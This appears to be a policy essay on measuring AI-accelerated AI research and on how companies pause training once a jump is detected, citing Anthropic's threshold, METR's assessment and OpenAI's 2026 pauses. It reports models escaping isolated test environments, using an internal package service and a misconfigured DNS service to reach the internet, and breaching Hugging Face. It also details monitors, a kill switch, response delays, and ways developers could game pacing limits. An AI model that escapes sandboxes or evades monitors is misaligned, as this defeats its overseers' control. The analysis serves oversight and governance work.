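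Even with these conditions, whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on choices the policy leaves open. On dprkay's reading of Anthropic's index, the pace rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, a factor of 1.93. If the baseline were 14 points instead, the factor would be 2.07, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions.

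The choice of measure affects the result even more than the choice of baseline. At OpenAI, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, but the ECI trend did not change at that time. The same company could therefore far exceed a twofold threshold on one measure without coming close to it on another.

Readers can also misunderstand how much of the speedup AI must cause. Anthropic's rule requires AI to cause much of a doubling in pace, not to double it alone. METR's central figures imply that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) raises a similar problem for regulators, who would need to define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement before writing rules about it.

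### Anthropic's threshold, from July to November 2026

Anthropic was the first of these companies to test its threshold publicly, and it changed its position several times in under four months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Date at which METR later assessed whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes its risk report, putting the acceleration below 2 |
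| Late September | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimates an acceleration of at least 1.5 |
| October 26 | Anthropic files to sell shares and warns that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| November 2 | An amended filing adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR judges it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it |
| November 9 | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 puts that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty |
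| November 10 | A second amendment announces that Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued. The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low.

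METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because "less than two" was accurate but a reader of the public report could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3.

Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold in July, and METR didn't conclude that it certainly had. METR also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, because the threshold is meant as an early warning and a company can cross it before its models become dangerous. Cotra read METR's findings on the pace in October and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The views are compatible because they concern dates three months apart.

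Anthropic based its November 10 decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The filing concerned the direction of the whole research programme, so it did not contradict the system card's statement a day earlier that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold.

Basing the decision on expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend in them will decide months late. But if Anthropic's policy already allowed it to act on expectations, the August debate about whether the true figure was 1.97 or slightly above 2 mattered less, because with a central estimate just below 2, even a modest expected increase would have been enough. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it thought its estimate was too high and that it had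 no reliable forecast of a further rise. Outsiders can't judge that reply without seeing its forecasts.

METR saw some of those forecasts before Anthropic redacted them. Zinner adds that the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic's decision that it had crossed its own threshold is therefore harder to check than its earlier decision that it hadn't.

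A single yes-or-no threshold also hides how uncertain the measurement is. METR's central estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true pace was at least 2 was about 40%. Publishing that probability would have been more useful than publishing "not yet". Updating it as new evidence arrived would have let readers see the company gradually approach the threshold over the summer. The calculation leaves out uncertainty about the method, so the true probability could be well above or below 40%.

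Delay added to the problem, because METR published its judgement 113 days after July 15. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 9 points on the company's index in that time, more than the gap between its best public model and the unreleased one from November. METR's team was examining the data for most of that period, so a faster review would need continuous access instead of a single long visit. Brinsa cites a Reuters report from October that Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access to its models. That may help with testing, but it wouldn't by itself give METR the internal research data.

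Anthropic also published its decision in an unusual place, its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Business reporters had other things to look for in these filings. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) introduced the November 2 amendment with the company's revenue, losses and computing commitments, and mentioned the new safety text last.

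The share sale may have made disclosure faster as well as less visible. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, and Anthropic amended its filing twice in just over two weeks, while its risk reports appear every three to six months. Most of what the public learned about the threshold this autumn came from METR and from the legal process for the share sale, which a company goes through only once.

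In the same filings, Anthropic warned in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added in November that this had already happened to it. Published estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a later one and about 1.9 in METR's assessment. The rise partly reflects new models and partly better data about old ones. Either way, a company that planned around the first figure would have expected a slower pace than METR measured.

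### Measures from inside the company

Test scores and share filings both reveal an acceleration late. Records of how a company does its research could reveal one earlier, because staff change how they work as soon as a better model arrives. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of this kind to track how much research AI does, whether safety work is keeping up with capability work, and whether people can still oversee the process.

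| What the company would record | What a change could reveal | Effort, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks, and staff surveys | Whether AI helps capability research more than safety research | Fairly low |
| Number of researchers, use of computing power, and capital's share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing human labour in practice | Fairly low |
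| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and the permissions that AI systems have | Whether people are handing over control | Moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they still do, or check, the work themselves | Moderate |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the research process | Whether AI systems are working against their instructions | Somewhat higher |
| Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI | How much AI really speeds up each kind of work | High |
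| Later reviews of whether oversight caught the errors it should have | How many serious errors people miss | Highest |

Some of these measures change quickly. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, and a company can update a figure like that every day. The figure is ambiguous on its own, though, since staff might be wasting the compute. The paper therefore recommends using several measures together. For instance, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in its work, the company has a much stronger reason for concern than either trend alone would give.

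The paper's central idea for safety is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research process needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,500 code changes a day and its researchers can properly review 2,000, so people can check everything. If the agents' output doubles every four months, it reaches 3,000 changes a day after four months, and a third of them go without proper review. After a year, output is 12,000 a day and people can review only one change in six. No benchmark score would show this, and neither would a count of reviews, which would level off at 2,000 a day.

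AI could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept, and AI reviewers can check far more code than people can. But if the reviewer and the author are copies of the same model, they may miss the same errors. The company should plant known errors in a sample of changes and measure how many its human and AI reviewers find together. This would be a small, regular version of the later reviews that Chan and colleagues rank as the most demanding measure.

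Companies may not want to publish all this, because figures on spending and computing power could help competitors, and records of how individual researchers use their time raise privacy concerns. The paper suggests that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Outside organisations could estimate the number of researchers and the use of computing power from public sources.

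Industry-wide totals would come too late and be too coarse to reveal a jump inside one laboratory. To detect one, an auditor would need each company's own figures and the date when most of its staff got access to each new model. METR found that date useful at Anthropic because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. If the share of research done by AI, the use of computing power and the number of unreviewed changes all rose within weeks of that date, the auditor could link the acceleration to a particular model while its successor was still in training.

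## Stopping or slowing once a jump is detected

A warning helps only if the developer acts before the model becomes much more capable or starts building its successor. The developer has to notice the problem, decide what to do, halt the work, and keep it halted until it is safe to resume. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the most detailed public examples of a developer halting work. Both followed security breaches, so they show how a company stops work, but not whether it would recognise a takeoff.

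### The pause announced in August

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on systems meant to have no internet connection. The models got past the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), AI agents used an internal service for software packages as a message board and a route to the internet. The service failed on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI didn't plan to release.

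On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the highest risk level for cyber capability in its safety framework. It announced its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Immediately after the breach, the company stopped using frontier models in any research run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. As of August 18, its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

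By then, OpenAI had begun to isolate model-written code more strictly and to put more barriers between research jobs and the internet. It had also extended its monitoring, which previously focused on the runs it considered riskiest, to all RL training and evaluation where its stronger models used tools. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

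OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A company with a fixed number of chips for both would therefore get about 17% less work from its models.

### The pause from September 20 to October 1

The safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack soon proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On September 20, an agent working on a search task in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, it investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of its systems, 日本時事新聞 reports.

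In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, also argues for a higher standard, under which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk based on evidence. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

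### Halting a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment training alone can prevent harm. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

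Staff can also stop jobs through a central system that connects all research work in which models generate output. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

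If Control Room itself fails, model output stops too. This is a sensible default because powerful models shouldn't keep running without a control system.

Stopping a model from generating output also stops RL, because the model learns from its own attempts. A developer needs another way to stop pretraining, which doesn't require the model to generate anything. The developer also needs to be able to cut off its own staff's access to a model. OpenAI describes internal use as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Halting the model at that stage wouldn't undo changes it had already made.

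### The slowest part of the response

The September breach shows where the time goes.

| Step | Time taken in September | OpenAI's target |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring flags the behaviour | Within 15 minutes | Alert within 30 minutes |
| A person starts to review it | 3 more minutes | None published |
| OpenAI stops the job | 2.5 more hours | For the most serious alerts, pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
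| Model output stops after a decision | Not published separately | Within 35 seconds |
| Training of the most capable models resumes | October 1 | None published |

Nearly 90% of the time before the job stopped passed after a person had started reviewing the alert. If the alert was of the most serious kind, following the August rule would have stopped the job about two hours sooner. Eliminating the 35 seconds would make almost no difference.

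Deciding whether to halt would probably take much longer after a jump in ability than after a clear violation, such as a model reaching the internet when it should have no access, because a score 4 points above forecast may just be due to chance. Suppose a developer tests checkpoints every week, takes three days to repeat a surprising test, and then spends ten days deciding what to do. Up to 20 days would pass between the jump and the halt. In the hypothetical takeoff of 140 ECI points a year, the developer's models would gain nearly 8 points in that time.

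The developer could instead have any alarm pause the run automatically, then repeat the test and make the decision during the pause. That would cut the longest delay to about a week, or 2.7 points. The alarm described earlier has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm in each test, so a 12-week run would have about 0.3 false alarms on average. If each took three days to clear up, the run would lose less than a day on average. With so little time lost, the developer can use a sensitive alarm and pause without waiting for a second test to confirm it.

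Deciding when to resume training is harder than stopping it. After a security breach, the developer can fix the vulnerability and test the fix, but a model that has become unexpectedly capable will be just as capable when the pause ends. The pause will probably end when managers lose patience unless the developer decides in advance what evidence would justify resuming.

### What the companies have promised to do

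OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it requires such safeguards during development, even if the company plans no release. Producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 counts as Critical. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This process could easily take longer than the technical halt.

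Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety case before both large-scale internal use and external release of a model that reaches its research-automation thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies conditions for halting development as one feature of company policies.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy therefore didn't commit Anthropic to pausing on its own when the company announced in November that it had met its threshold for research acceleration.

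*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised this change. He also objected that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a separate document that supplements the policy, has no binding rules for models used only inside the company. The second objection may matter more for the risk of a takeoff during training, because a model can speed up research long before its release.

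Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He argued that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. He also listed safety measures that had hurt the company commercially, including strict safeguards against biological misuse and its support for a California AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic has made costly choices, but thinks a company can be better than the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

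Flexibility is useful when a company doesn't know what future models will be like, because a rule written years earlier may stop harmless work and allow dangerous work. But flexibility also lets a company reinterpret its obligations just when stopping becomes expensive. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the company would stop a training run that was putting it ahead of its rivals.

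The two companies' written promises don't fully predict their behaviour. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that by late September, Anthropic too had reported slowing its RL training to improve safety.

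### The cost of stopping alone

A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence over how others develop AI, while its rivals continue towards the same danger. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a laboratory can lose ground by holding back alone, whereas common rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do.

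The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts. If rivals gain 28 ECI points a year, a company that pauses for 11 days loses less than one point relative to them, and one that pauses for two weeks loses about one. A company that pauses for six months loses 14 points, about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. If AI is also accelerating research, the company falls further behind, because it has weaker models to help build its next ones.

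OpenAI's pauses seem to have done it little competitive harm. TheZvi reports that the company's November internal model was well ahead of GPT-6.2 on pretraining loss, but this is weak evidence because the first pause mainly affected RL. Still, competition is a poor reason to refuse a pause of a few days while staff investigate an alarm, though it is a much better reason to want an agreement before a pause of several months.

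### Proposals for common limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. These evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside banks and said Anthropic would start immediately, whatever its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this part of the essay, in which Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing.

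In November, Pachocki suggested basing shared limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which would change as human capabilities grew and confidence in safety improved. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't specified the threshold or what counts as passing.

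TheZvi quotes a METR employee who considers pretraining loss a much better basis for pacing than training compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. For example, a limit of 10²⁶ operations wouldn't have stopped most of the 2026 Claude models, many of which used far less compute, as 机器之心 reports.

In his December reply, Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's idea but identified three problems with using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes:

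- **Loss misses what RL adds.** A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's test would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.
- **Developers can make the number worse on purpose.** They could change their training methods in ways that raise the measured loss without weakening the model, so evading the limit would cost almost nothing.
- **A limit could push developers towards riskier training.** If only pretraining were limited, companies would do more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

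Kaplan suggests also tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He disagrees with Pachocki less than it first appears, because Pachocki also wanted to use other measurements. It matters which measurements would require companies to slow or stop, because if companies tracked Kaplan's measures but had to stop only when loss crossed a limit, the first and third problems would remain.

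### Two ways around a limit

A developer that wanted to keep progressing could shift its effort to RL. It could also obey the limit while collecting better training methods, then use them all when the limit rose. Lorica mentions both possibilities in his account of Anthropic's reply.

A series of limits can still keep jumps small if a company saves up improvements while it waits. Suppose the limits are 0.02 apart in pretraining loss, and research continues at OpenAI's 2026 pace of 0.156 a year. During a six-month wait, the company would find enough improvements to lower its loss by about 0.08, or four steps. Once it is allowed past the first limit, it can immediately train a model that uses the next 0.02, but it must then stop and meet the next safety milestone. The spacing between limits therefore controls the size of each jump in pretraining, however much the company has saved. If there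 were only one limit, the company could use the whole 0.08 at once when it was lifted.

But the company could use the saved methods to run its existing models with less compute instead of building better ones. If software efficiency triples in a year, six months of progress lets the same chips run about 1.7 times as many equally capable AI researchers. The extra researchers would strengthen the research loop without changing the loss.

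| Proposal | If the developer shifts to RL | If it saves better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Common limits on loss alone | The limit misses the gain | A series of limits restrains better base models, but not cheaper ones |
| OpenAI's limits relative to human ability | Tests can catch the gain if they draw out the model's full ability | Each new model faces the next threshold, but cheaper copies may not |
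| Amodei's embedded evaluators | They could see the shift, but need a limit to enforce | They could find the methods if they had access to research records |
| Kaplan's wider set of measures | Capability tests can catch the gain after training | The measure of research acceleration could reveal the effect, though imprecisely |

None of these proposals fully addresses a jump during an RL run. Testing the finished model shows what RL added, but the model may already be dangerous at a checkpoint weeks earlier. A limit on capability would have to apply to checkpoints as well, and exceeding it would have to trigger the automatic pause described above.

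Kaplan's measure of AI-driven acceleration is the most relevant to an explosion but also the least precise. METR's results for Anthropic varied so much with its assumptions that a company wanting to continue could choose assumptions that put its result below a limit of 2. Companies would need to agree on the calculation before any of them approached the limit, and set the limit low enough to allow for error.

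### What outsiders would have to check

To verify a limit on loss, an outside evaluator would need to measure every base model's loss per character on the same new text. The evaluator would also need a complete list of training runs, because a company could submit one model and withhold another. For RL, it would need the compute used, each checkpoint's scores, and the date staff first had access to each model.

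Saved methods are harder to find, because they may exist only in researchers' notes. The evaluator could ask the company to train a small model every month with a fixed amount of compute and the best methods it knows. If these models kept getting better during a pause, the company would be building up unused progress. The test would give only a minimum estimate of that progress, because the company could withhold its best ideas, or the ideas might help only at large scale.

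Cotra fears that people are discussing verification before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Her objection applies most strongly to the milestones a company would have to reach before continuing, because an evaluator can check whether it has stopped a run much more easily than whether it has learned enough to restart one.

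Independence is another difficulty. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research centre with employees of AI laboratories. METR criticised Anthropic's public risk report in November, so it is willing to contradict the company, which counts against the strongest version of Gyges's argument. But it had no power to stop Anthropic's redactions. The comparison with bank supervisors fails here too, because supervisors get their authority from the law rather than from the bank.

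### Bills in the US Congress

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports combining collective action by laboratories with government measures to change incentives, monitor companies and encourage international cooperation. It promises concrete proposals on pacing but doesn't yet include them.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

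| Proposal | Main provision for slowing or stopping | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures would take 18 months to start |

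Approval before release would do little about a takeoff inside a laboratory. The SAFE AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It would allow limits on the pace of progress and place government evaluators inside AI companies, with legal authority that METR lacks. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

The draft's main weakness is timing. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, any pause before then would depend on the companies' own rules and any agreements between them.
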